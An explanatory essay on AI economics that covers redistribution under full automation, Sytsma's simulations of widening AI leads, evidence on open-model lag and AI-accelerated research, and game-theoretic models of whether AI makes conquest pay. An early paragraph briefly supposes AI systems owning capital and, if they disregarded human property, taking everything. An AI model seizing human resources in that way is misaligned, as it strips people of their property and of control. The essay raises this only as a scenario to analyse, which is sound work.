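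If AI remains a tool, or can automate only some essential tasks, human thinking stays scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. Inequality rises for a while and then falls back towards its old level. If AI can do every essential task, labour's share falls towards zero. The share that goes to AI software eventually does too, because software is easy to copy onto any suitable machine. Chips and robots then limit output, and the share that goes to the owners of physical capital rises towards 100%. Software companies could still do extremely well in the meantime.

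Growiec and colleagues also consider an economy in which AI systems own some of the capital. Even if these systems respected human property, the human economy could shrink to a tiny part of the whole. If they didn't, they could take everything, and redistribution policy would no longer matter.

The table shows each policy's long-run effect on inequality among people, assuming people keep control. The direction of each effect is the same whether automation is partial or full. Every policy except universal basic capital pays out its revenue equally to everyone.

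| Policy | Inequality of ownership | Inequality of income |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Falls | Falls |
| Tax on capital, including chips and robots | Unchanged | Falls |
| Sale of permits to build chips and robots | Unchanged | Falls |
| Tax on land or energy | Unchanged | Probably falls, but less |
| Tax on consumption | Unchanged | Probably falls, but less |
| Tax on the use of AI software | Unchanged | Unchanged |

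With full automation, a capital tax at rate τ, with the revenue shared equally, multiplies every income gap by (1 − τ). Suppose one person earns 90 from capital and another earns 10. A 50% tax leaves them with 45 and 5 and raises 50. Each then receives 25, so they end up with 70 and 30, and the gap falls from 80 to 40.

A tax on AI software could reduce inequality at first, because a handful of companies dominate the market, but it stops working as software's share of income falls. A consumption tax is useful during the transition and does less harm to investment than a capital tax, but it would miss much of the economy if AI systems used most of the output to build more machines. The model doesn't include land or energy, so the result for taxes on them is an informed guess.

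The basic income also has to grow with the economy. At the 18% growth rate in Coefficient Giving's model, a fixed payment that began at a fifth of average income would be less than 4% of average income after ten years. The payment would still buy the same machine-made goods, but less land.

Owners therefore have an incentive to keep its growth slow. Under a capital tax they keep their property, so they also have a reason to hide it, move it abroad or lobby against the tax. Growiec and colleagues suggest that universal basic capital would create better incentives, though they call this point speculative. Permits might be harder to evade than taxes, because the state collects the money before anyone builds the machines.

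A weakness of universal basic capital is that people can sell what they own. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992. Many sold them cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. Growiec and colleagues therefore think that citizens should not be able to transfer or accumulate their holdings.

A country behind the leaders in AI might have less income to draw on for any of these policies. If foreigners own many of the robots, the gap between the country's rich and poor may be smaller, but only because part of the profit has gone abroad.

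The model makes no numerical forecasts. It also assumes that the distribution of each kind of property stays constant unless policy changes it, which would be wrong if large investors kept earning higher returns than small ones. Its strongest result is that if chips and robots become the bottleneck, a government that taxes only AI software will eventually have little revenue to share.

### What evidence would favour each side

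Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022 (the OECD's members are mostly rich democracies), whereas oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take a large shift towards the oil-state pattern as a sign that the intelligence curse had begun.

Revenue alone is a poor test, however. Corporation tax, most of it from foreign multinationals, already makes up more than a quarter of Ireland's tax revenue, yet Ireland still funds its schools and holds free elections. But Ireland also still needs its workers, so its example doesn't refute the theory.

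Better evidence would come from countries where labour's share of income had fallen far. If their governments let spending on schools and benefits shrink relative to output, weakened elections, or automated the police without new checks on who commands them, the case for an intelligence curse would be much stronger. Autocracies would be especially informative, because their citizens can't vote the ruler out. If an autocrat who no longer needed workers or feared a revolt kept improving public health, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

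The case that redistribution can last would be stronger if a democracy promised its citizens a fixed share of capital income and kept the promise through recessions, changes of government and lobbying by capital owners. Alaska's 2016 dividend cut is slight evidence against that case, although voters could still have elected legislators who would restore the full dividend. A generous scheme that began while employers still needed most people would provide little evidence until employers stopped needing them.

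## Do early leads grow or shrink?

Davidson expects a lead in AI to help the leader get further ahead, while people who expect the gains to spread think rivals will copy the leader faster than it can pull away. Both effects can occur at once, so whether the lead grows or shrinks depends on which is stronger. Tobias Sytsma models them together in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND.

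Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening, so that the follower has no feasible way to close it soon enough to matter. Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage concerns the power to dominate, whereas Sytsma's concept concerns economic resources and depends more on whether the gap is growing than on its size. A country with only twice its rival's income has a decisive economic advantage if feedback will keep widening the gap, but even a tenfold lead doesn't qualify if the rival is catching up.

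### How the gaps feed one another

The model compares a leading bloc with a following one and tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is, and the deployment gap is the difference in how much work they give it. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs, and the capital gap covers other productive assets, such as factories.

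Better AI gets used more widely. That use produces data and experience that help improve it, and the extra income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use. Meanwhile, the follower copies the technology, adopts it in its own firms and builds its own data centres.

If hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over, two equations determine whether the lead grows:

Yearly change in x = λx·x + β·z

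Yearly change in z = ρ·x + λz·z

x is the technology gap and z is the deployment gap. β measures how much AI improves through use, and ρ measures how much its use spreads as it improves. λx and λz are the rates at which each gap would grow without the other, so a negative value means the gap shrinks. At λx = −0.14, for example, half the technology gap would disappear in about five years. A positive λx means better AI helps its owner improve AI so much that the gap widens despite copying.

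Suppose both are negative, so that AI isn't improving itself fast enough to outrun imitation. If something held the technology gap at 1, the deployment gap would settle at ρ divided by the size of λz, where new use and the follower's catching up cancel out. A deployment gap of that size could support a technology gap of βρ/(λxλz), since the two minus signs cancel. If the result is more than 1, each trip round the loop ends with a larger gap than it began with. The lead therefore widens when

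βρ > λxλz

An early lead widens when better AI and wider use reinforce each other more strongly than other forces close the gaps in quality and use. Sytsma illustrates this with a "scaling wall", where AI progress stalls and rivals catch up, and a "flywheel", where the reinforcement is strong.

| | Scaling wall | Flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| β (improvement through use) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ (wider use through improvement) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
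| λx (technology gap by itself) | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| λz (deployment gap by itself) | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| λxλz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Lead | Shrinks | Grows |

The follower copies almost as quickly in the flywheel as it does at the scaling wall, and the lead grows anyway.

Growing leads quickly become extreme in this model. Sytsma measures the gaps as logarithms, so each doubling of a gap squares the ratio between the two blocs. A twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold. With the flywheel's values and plentiful hardware, the gaps would eventually double about once a year.

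Hardware wouldn't stay plentiful for long at that speed. When it runs short, the leader can use its AI only as fast as it can build data centres. The lead then grows if

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

where μ is how strongly a higher income speeds up hardware building and λh is how fast the hardware gap closes by itself. In the flywheel scenario, μ is 0.1 and λh is −0.2, so the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02. The lead still grows, but the gaps take about four and a half years to double. A chip shortage can therefore slow the leader down without letting the follower catch up. Trouble raising money for factories has a similar effect. It delays the leader's gains, but as long as hardware is plentiful it can't turn a growing lead into a shrinking one.

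### What happened in 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values of these coefficients, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random ones. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly. Each run covered 20 years.

| Head start | Lead shrank, fast capital | Lead shrank, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
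|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The hundredfold gap is in income, and a leader that starts out equal to the follower has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach it in 20 years. A longer head start made a gap that large more common but hardly changed how often leads shrank, because whether a lead grows or shrinks depends on the coefficients and not on where the blocs begin.

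In the remaining runs the lead grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages too, but that label may be too strong, since a follower would have 20 years to respond to a gap of that size.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had AI that reinforced its own progress (a positive λx). In another 80, the leader reached that gap by reinvesting its income in hardware. The flywheel alone produced it in two runs, largely because growing use of AI usually ran into a hardware shortage first.

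Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent a hundredfold gap by acting once the leader was five times richer. The strongest package of measures restricted the leader's access to advanced computing and its ability to build more. It prevented the gap in 92.8% of the runs without self-reinforcing AI progress but in only 11.5% of the runs with it. When it failed in the second group, it delayed the gap by about 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, but the package still worked in only about a quarter of the runs in that group.

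The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs, and the 11.5% depends on how strong Sytsma assumed the measures would be. The measures lower λx by 0.06, so if λx starts at 0.3, it falls only to 0.24 and the lead keeps widening. Followers can also rarely deny a leader much. American chip controls are a case of the leader restricting a follower, and China's limits on rare earth exports are a closer match.

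### Why the shares aren't probabilities

The shares in the table depend on the ranges Sytsma chose and on his decision to make every value within a range equally likely, so they don't show that a leader in AI has about a 50% chance of becoming a hundred times richer than its rival.

The range for λx matters most. It runs from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws are positive, and within Sytsma's ranges a positive λx makes the lead grow whatever the other coefficients are. The choice of range therefore determined most of the growing leads. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of them, or 78%, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the roughly 1,500 others did, or about 5%. Someone who accepted the rest of the model but gave self-reinforcing progress (a positive λx) a 10% chance would put the probability of a hundredfold gap at about 13%.

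Sytsma based the top of the range on estimates of how much automated research might speed up software progress. He assumed that half of that progress would improve the AI an economy uses and that a quarter of the speed-up would survive copying. Studies of past progress give some support for the first assumption, but the second is a guess. If only a tenth of the speed-up survived, the top of the range would be about 0.2, and roughly 40% of draws would be positive.

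The coefficients also stay constant for 20 years. In reality, a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, some leads that grow without limit in the model would level off, though perhaps at a very high level. He drew each coefficient independently, although a country that copies technology quickly probably adopts it quickly too.

The model leaves out trade in goods and AI services, so an American company can't hire out its AI to a German factory. Governments also don't form alliances or go to war. Every run assumes that AI can fully replace human labour and that people keep control of it. Sytsma presents the results as a map of the conditions under which leads grow, and that is the best use of them. Some evidence from 2026 bears on where the world is on that map.

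### How far behind open models are

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained model, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. A country with enough computing power can therefore use AI as good as the best open models, even if none of its companies can build a leading model.

Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. That gap is 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one scale, and is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months, or 7 points. The two estimates are less than a year apart, so the extra month could be the start of a trend or noise.

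How far open models lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. Public tests may also overstate the ability of models whose developers prepared for them.

Even on a single scale, a lag in months may not show how far apart two models' scores are. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) compares models on a different index, where the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that score. By then the best closed model scored 60, and nobody knew how long GLM-5.2's makers would need to reach that level.

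Open models have become more useful in practice. DeepSeek's R1 attracted enormous attention in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and other tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, is more cautious. He writes that every four to six months a new open model sets off talk that the gap with closed models has never been smaller. The leading open models used to come from Meta and now come from Chinese companies.

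A lag of four months is evidence that copying has kept up so far. At the top of Sytsma's range for λx, a gap of 7 points would grow to more than 11 in a year if nothing else changed, and Epoch's estimates show no such increase. But a steady lag isn't a direct measure of λx, because the leader keeps adding new advances while the follower copies old ones. As with Davidson's lags in output, the same four months would mean a gap of 16 points instead of 8 if models improved twice as fast.

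The lag also covers only released models. A company that kept its best model for its own research could be further ahead than any public comparison shows. Open developers can train on the answers of closed models, so the lag might grow if closed companies stopped selling access.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

The runs with self-reinforcing progress make up most of Sytsma's extreme outcomes, so the main empirical question is whether better AI makes AI research much faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or chips. In their model, three quantities multiplied together have to exceed 1:

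return to research × effect of AI capability on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

The return to research compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency with the growth of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, so reaching a given capability level takes about a third as much computing as it did the year before. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has also tripled each year, so they set the return at 1. They put the effect of better algorithms at 6.5, which means that tripling efficiency adds about 7 ECI points. The threshold for the remaining quantity is 1 divided by 6.5, so each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%.

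Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, because people were judging their own productivity. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The table applies each figure to the same 16 points. The last column uses a higher estimate that Cunningham and colleagues also cite, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples, this estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%.

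| Gain in research productivity over 16 ECI points | Gain per point | Above the 15% threshold? | Above a 7% threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 2% | No | No |
| Twofold | 4% | No | No |
| Fourfold | 9% | No | Yes |
| Ninefold | 15% | About equal | Yes |

The conclusion that AI progress isn't yet self-sustaining is fairly safe if the true gain is twofold, but much less safe if it is fourfold. The 9% is an average since early 2025, and the effect is probably growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two researchers who worked on the paper, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

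Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI is already speeding up the company's work, though it can't yet design and build its own successor without people. It also reports that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that doesn't necessarily mean they made eight times as much progress. Anthropic has the best view of its own research, but it also has a commercial interest in how people see its models.

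*Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, because adding AI agents and computing power brings more repetition and waste. Experiments are one source of friction. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other work outside final training runs. If AI produces ten times as many ideas but a company can test only twice as many, most have to wait.

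This bottleneck favours whoever has the most chips. Cunningham and colleagues also discuss evidence that many recent algorithmic improvements help most at very large scale, so a follower that copied them might gain little without the hardware. In Sytsma's model, hardware improves AI only by allowing wider use, so the model may understate how much a lead in chips reinforces itself.

Faster AI research wouldn't automatically widen a lead, though. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that organisations that share their improvements can enter self-amplifying growth together even when none of them could do it alone. Followers would then take part in the very fast progress. Faster research also might not make the leader much richer. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might get better quickly at work where answers are easy to check, such as improving an algorithm, but much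 more slowly at messier jobs. A lead of that kind would contribute much less to Sytsma's income gap.

### Adoption and hardware

In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or less than half a percent a year.

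If AI has barely changed output in most firms, no country can yet have gained a large lead from how widely its firms use it. The survey also suggests that ρ is low, since models improved greatly over those three years and firms' productivity apparently didn't. Both could change quickly if AI became able to do whole jobs instead of parts of them. There's even less evidence on β. AI companies learn from their customers' use, but nobody has published a measurement of how much worse their models would be without it.

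The world's stock of AI computing power has been growing much faster, about 3.3-fold a year, which doubles it every seven months. An earlier RAND model, in Sytsma's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025), suggests why this matters. It compared an economy that used AI only as a tool with one in which AI agents could replace workers. The rate of investment in computing and the number of agents each unit of computing could run had the largest effects on how much faster the second economy grew. In about 2% of simulations, the second economy grew more slowly than the first because its agents were inefficient and it had too little computing power for them.

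For the 2026 model, Sytsma based the strength of reinvestment, μ, on the share of its output a country might put into AI infrastructure. World spending on cloud infrastructure was about $410 billion a year in late 2025, roughly 0.4% of world output. If μ is 0.004, the technology gap closes by half in five years and λh is −0.2, β would have to be about 7 for reinvestment to widen a lead, but Sytsma's range for β stops at 1. If μ rose to 0.1, which he compares to a wartime mobilisation, a β of 0.14 would be enough.

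Spending as a share of output is a poor guide to μ, which describes how much faster a richer bloc's hardware grows, because even a small share of output can make a small stock of chips grow very quickly. The United States has also received a far larger share of the chips than its share of world output, so national income hasn't determined where they go.

AI companies also finance most of their spending from outside investment rather than revenue. This lets a leader build before its AI has earned much, but the building could stop if investors lost confidence. Local opposition is another limit, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from *The Economist*.

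### What would show that leads had begun to grow

Sytsma recommends watching the strength of the feedback instead of waiting for AI to pass a particular milestone. A dramatic new model might only show that everyone is moving faster. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* also points out that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible.

| What to measure | Leads shrinking | Leads growing |
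|---|---|---|
| Capability gap after the leader makes a large advance | Followers close it within months | The larger the gap, the faster it widens |
| Gain in research productivity from each improvement in AI | Below the threshold, or similar for followers | Above the threshold for the leader but not for followers |
| Effect of customers' use on later models | Models improve about as much without it | Companies with more users improve faster for the same spending |
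| Growth of computing power | The follower's stock grows faster | The leader's AI income pays for faster growth than the follower can afford |

AI companies hold most of the information needed for the second and third rows. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and how fast their algorithms are improving. Companies could also give a more capable model to randomly chosen teams and compare how much research those teams and the others finish. To find out how far a shortage of computing power limits research, they could randomly vary the staff and computing power that teams receive, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve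 little, AI that can replace researchers would mainly help companies that already have spare chips.

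## Does AI make seizing resources pay better than trading for them?

Sytsma's model leaves out war, and Davidson assumes peace when he argues that one country could outgrow the rest. But a country that is ahead could also seize what others own, and one that is falling behind could try to seize what it can't build.

Powerful countries today mostly trade with weak ones instead of destroying them, and the economist Garett Jones has suggested that superintelligent AI might also find trade more profitable. *AGI and War* argues that trade pays better only while most of the value comes from people, who are much harder to seize than property. After AGI, a conqueror could replace the population with copies of its own AI systems, and the territory would keep producing and trading.

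An invented example shows how large the change could be. A neighbour produces 100 a year, 55 from work and 45 from property. A conqueror could collect a tenth of the income from work and half of the income from property, which comes to 28. It would spend 20 a year holding the country and lose 10 a year in gains from trade, leaving it 2 worse off. If AI changed the split to 5 from work and 95 from property, the same conqueror would collect 48 and end up 18 better off.

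### What a conqueror might not get

That calculation assumes the property survives the war. If the fighting wrecked half of it, the conqueror would collect only about 24 and lose about 6 a year. When a coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 1991, retreating soldiers set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Even a plant captured in working order may produce nothing. In March 2022, Russian troops took Europe's largest nuclear power station, Zaporizhzhia. Its last reactor stopped supplying the grid that September, and the plant generated no electricity for the next three years.

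Owners can also sabotage their machines. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable their most advanced chip-making machines if China invaded Taiwan. A defender could also wipe the AI software that ran its factories. The conqueror might install its own, as *AGI and War* assumes, but it would still need spare parts and the old owners' unwritten knowledge. Ore deposits are safer to seize because nobody can disable them.

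Even unlikely retaliation can outweigh the gain from conquest. If the conqueror's own economy produces 400 a year, a 5% chance of losing it in a nuclear war costs 20 a year on average, more than the 18 it hoped to gain. So Winter-Levy's point about Russia and North Korea also applies to theft. Other countries could also refuse to trade with the conqueror, which would hurt it most if it still bought its chips or machine tools abroad.

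Trade doesn't always make countries safer. In *Economics of Conflict*, a survey of the field, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) list the destructiveness of war and the gains from producing together among the reasons for rivals to settle. But they also discuss models in which trade in a disputed resource leads both sides to buy more weapons, which can cost more than the trade brings in.

### Hirshleifer's model

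A richer country has more to lose by moving resources from production to fighting, so it isn't certain to gain from a fight. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer contenders often improve their position because they have good reason to put relatively more into fighting. Heley (2022), in a later walk-through also titled *The Paradox of Power*, sets out the model's equations.

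Each side has resources R and divides them between production, E, and fighting, F. Together they produce a total income of

I = A(E₁^(1/s) + E₂^(1/s))^s

where A is productivity and s measures how much each side's production depends on the other's. When s is 1, the two efforts simply add up. All the income goes into a common pool, and the first side's share is

p₁ = F₁^m / (F₁^m + F₂^m)

This is a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's fighting effort into its chance of winning or its share of the prize. The exponent m measures how decisive the conflict is. A side that puts in twice its opponent's fighting effort gets two thirds of the income when m is 1, but 94% when m is 4.

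Suppose the richer side has 80, the poorer side has 20, and both A and s are 1. Each side chooses the fighting effort that gives it the most income, taking the other's choice as given. More fighting gets it a larger share of a smaller pool. When m is 1, the richer side's best choice satisfies

F₂(100 − F₁ − F₂) = F₁(F₁ + F₂)

and the poorer side faces the same condition with the subscripts swapped. If both could afford it, each would put 25 into fighting. The poorer side has only 20, so it fights with everything and produces nothing. Putting F₂ = 20 into the equation gives F₁² + 40F₁ − 1,600 = 0, so the richer side fights with about 24.7.

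| m | Richer side's fighting | Poorer side's fighting | Total income | Richer side's share | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 66.7 | 50% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 1 | 24.7 | 20 | 55.3 | 55% | 30.6 | 24.7 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 20 | 49.7 | 70% | 34.6 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 30.6 | 20 | 49.4 | 85% | 41.8 | 7.6 |

At m = 1 the poorer side begins with a fifth of the resources and ends with 45% of the income. Its income is 24.7, more than the 20 it could have produced in peace. Hirshleifer calls this the paradox of power. But the richer side does better as fighting becomes more decisive, and in this example its share of income exceeds its 80% share of resources once m passes about 3.2.

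Even at m = 4, fighting improves the richer side's position relative to its rival but leaves it with only 41.8, about half of what it could produce if nobody could take anything. However, the model covers only a single period. A victory that permanently removed the rival might be worth one period of low income, which is one reason for preventive war.

The paradox also holds for much larger gaps. If resources double monthly, a six-month lead would open a 64-fold gap. In Hirshleifer's model with m = 1, a follower with 1 unit against 64 would put all of it into fighting and get about 12% of the total income, eight times its share of resources. With m = 4, which makes fighting more decisive, it would get about 1%. A huge economic lead may therefore be worth much less than it appears, unless fighting is decisive.

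Interdependence also restrains the poorer side. Raising s from 1 to 2 makes the poorer side's production worth more when combined with the richer side's. With s = 2, m = 1 and resources of 80 and 20, the poorer side puts about 14.5 of its 20 units into fighting and gets 36% of the income. If AI let each country make everything it needed, s would fall towards 1 and the poorer side would have less reason to keep producing.

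### How people behave in the laboratory

Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, tested the model in 24 experiments with 279 people. Subjects played in pairs, each dividing their own resources between producing a joint income and competing for a share of it. Some kept the same partner throughout, while others changed partners every round.

The poorer partners gained on the richer ones under some of the rules for dividing income, as the model predicts. Duffy and Kim (2003) report in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* that people produced less when the rules favoured taking rather than producing. Most behaviour was close to what the theory predicts for selfish people, but subjects cooperated a little more. Those who kept the same partner cooperated more, perhaps because they had time to learn to trust each other.

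Duffy and Kim ran a harsher game, in which each of ten people chose to be a producer or a predator. In the theoretical equilibrium, about 77% would become predators, and the remaining producers would spend 77% of their time on defence. Output would then be about 5% of the maximum. Actual groups came fairly close to this equilibrium. In other sessions, an eleventh person decided how much time every producer had to spend on defence. Those groups largely eliminated predation, but their producers spent so much time on defence that output would still be only about a fifth of the maximum, compared with 5% in the equilibrium.

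*Bargaining Power with Endogenous Surplus* (Clarke and Sopher, 2017) reports an experiment in which most subjects spent too much preparing for a fight, yet many compromised even when fighting would have earned them more. In a deterrence experiment, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) found that trade reduced the risk of confrontation but didn't necessarily prevent arms races.

These results support Hirshleifer's account of incentives, but the subjects were playing for modest sums. They also had 16 rounds to practice, which a president deciding whether to invade does not, and generals may be more or less cautious than students. We also can't use the experiments to estimate the value of m in a real war. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of any contest success function when they wrote their survey.

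### Would AI make fighting more decisive?

Some of the best clues come from an earlier paper. In the formula above, a side that doesn't fight at all loses everything to an opponent with a single rifle. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, thought this was too extreme, because a victor has to find and extract the spoils even if nobody resists. He proposed an alternative based on the difference between the two efforts:

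p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(F₂ − F₁)))

Here k takes the place of m. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other, and k is 0.04. The first side spends about 66 on fighting, while the other spends nothing but still keeps about 7% of the prize. With this formula, neither side arms if k is low enough.

Hirshleifer thought the original formula suited an open battlefield where both sides had full information and their weapons never lost effectiveness. He thought the alternative suited wars with hiding places, poor information, and victors who got tired or distracted. AI could make wars more like that open battlefield. Drones that watched a whole country would leave fewer places to hide, and robot soldiers wouldn't get tired of an occupation. AI could also find a loser's mines, bank accounts and warehouses more easily, so the loser would keep less.

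Automation might raise m in another way. If every machine on both sides fought about equally well, the outcome would depend less on luck and morale and more on numbers. As m grows, the formula approaches Frederick Lanchester's combat equations, in which the larger force always wins. A side with 10% more forces wins 52% of the prize at m = 1, 59% at m = 4 and 87% at m = 20.

*Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2026) represents a technological advantage with a parameter separate from decisiveness. The same parameter can represent favourable geography. Suppose better weapons give the richer side in the 80-and-20 example four times the odds it would otherwise have, and m stays at 1. The richer side then puts 15.6 units into fighting instead of 24.7 and gets 76% of the income. Its income rises from 30.6 to 48.8, and the poorer side's falls from 24.7 to 15.6. A leader in AI could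 therefore gain from a technological edge even if war remained fairly indecisive.

An edge in weapons also matters more when decisiveness (m) is higher. If one side's weapons are three times as effective and both sides spend the same, the side with the better weapons gets 75% at m = 1 and nearly 99% at m = 4.

AI may instead help defenders. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models invasions and cyberattacks in which attackers and defenders both invest more. The added investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later. In a simple software example with the same pattern, a program has 20 flaws, each side independently finds each flaw with the same probability, and the attacker gets in if it finds one that the defender missed. If the probability is 5%, the attacker succeeds 62% of the time. At 50% it almost always succeeds, but at 99% it succeeds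 only 18% of the time, because the defender has fixed nearly every flaw.

If AI mostly lets both sides do more of what they already do, it could eventually favour defence, though things might get worse first. This depends on both sides having similar AI. If open models were about four months behind the best closed ones, most defenders would have AI nearly as capable as the attackers', unless a four-month lag had come to make a much larger difference in ability than it does now.

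Nuclear weapons also make a military advantage less decisive. A country with 300 warheads that can survive an attack keeps most of its security even if its rival has 3,000. To change that, AI would have to make it possible to find and destroy nearly every warhead or stop nearly every missile, not just improve the drones used on the border.

Wars might also become less costly to fight. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, finds that when attackers have a larger advantage, wars tend to be shorter, more decisive and less costly. Once attackers have the advantage, increasing it also reduces spending on arms during the war. Less costly wars do less damage, but a smaller gain is enough to make them worth starting.

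Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, concludes that a system of independent contenders lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone has enough income to survive. Otherwise it may give way to a hierarchy. Advanced AI could threaten both conditions by making victories more complete and leaving some countries with little to live on. But nobody has measured whether AI raises decisiveness, so predictions of easy conquest rely on a guess about their most important parameter.

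### What occupiers have taken from industrial economies

*AGI and War* assumes that conquerors can't get much from a country whose wealth comes from its people. The political scientist Peter Liberman argued otherwise in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996). He studied German occupations in both world wars, France's occupation of the Ruhr in 1923 and 1924, Japan's empire in East Asia, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless conqueror could profit from occupying an industrial society, because people in cities depend on wages, food deliveries and a central administration that an occupier can take over.

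Nazi Germany collected payments from France this way. French officials raised the money, French police kept order, and many French factories filled German orders. The payments came to roughly half of France's output in 1943, according to figures in *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?* (2008), by the economic historians Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White.

France did less well in the Ruhr, where German miners and railway workers refused to cooperate for most of 1923. The Soviet Union gained from its empire at first, removing whole factories from East Germany after 1945, but by the 1970s the empire had become a burden, because Moscow was selling its allies oil below the world price to keep their economies and governments stable.

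Liberman's evidence weakens the claim that AI would make conquest profitable for the first time. Sufficiently brutal conquerors could already exploit the people they ruled, but the cost of war and the armies opposing them usually stopped them. Germany gained from occupying France, but its defeat in 1945 outweighed those gains. AI could still make conquest more profitable by replacing the police, administrators and workers whose cooperation an occupier needs. A strike like the one in the Ruhr wouldn't work if robots ran the mines and the trains.

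Production has also changed since Liberman's cases. The political scientist Stephen Brooks argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that multinational companies now spread production of advanced goods across many countries, so a conqueror would capture only part of the process. Foreign firms would stop investing in the conquered country, and an occupier that restricted travel and communication would slow the innovation it wanted to exploit. He thought these obstacles mattered most among rich countries and much less in poor regions whose economies depended on raw materials.

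Taiwan illustrates Brooks's argument. An invader that captured TSMC's factories intact would still need machines and repairs from ASML in the Netherlands, along with chemicals and parts from Japan and the United States. AI would remove some of the obstacles he describes. A conqueror whose AI did the research wouldn't need to keep captive engineers creative. If it could also make its own machine tools and chemicals, the old suppliers' refusal to sell would no longer matter. But a country that could do all this would have less need of Taiwan's factories, and might want only the land and the power supply.

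### Conquest after a military lead

Europe's overseas empires are the main historical case of a long military lead. The economic historian Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), writes that Europeans had gained control of 35% of the globe by 1800 and 84% by 1914. He attributes this to gunpowder technology, including ships armed with cannon and fortresses that small garrisons could hold.

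China invented gunpowder, but Europe benefited more from it. In Hoffman's account, European rulers fought one another almost constantly, could raise large taxes for war, and used gunpowder weapons heavily, so they learned from each war how to improve their guns. The rulers also won the glory, while most of the burden fell on other people. China was often a single large empire, and its main enemies were horsemen from the steppe, against whom early guns were less useful.

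The history of European conquest supports the fear that a military lead encourages seizure. Many of the conquered societies had been trading with Europeans, and trade didn't protect them. But Spain's victories in the Americas depended not only on weapons but also on local allies and on smallpox, which killed a large part of the population.

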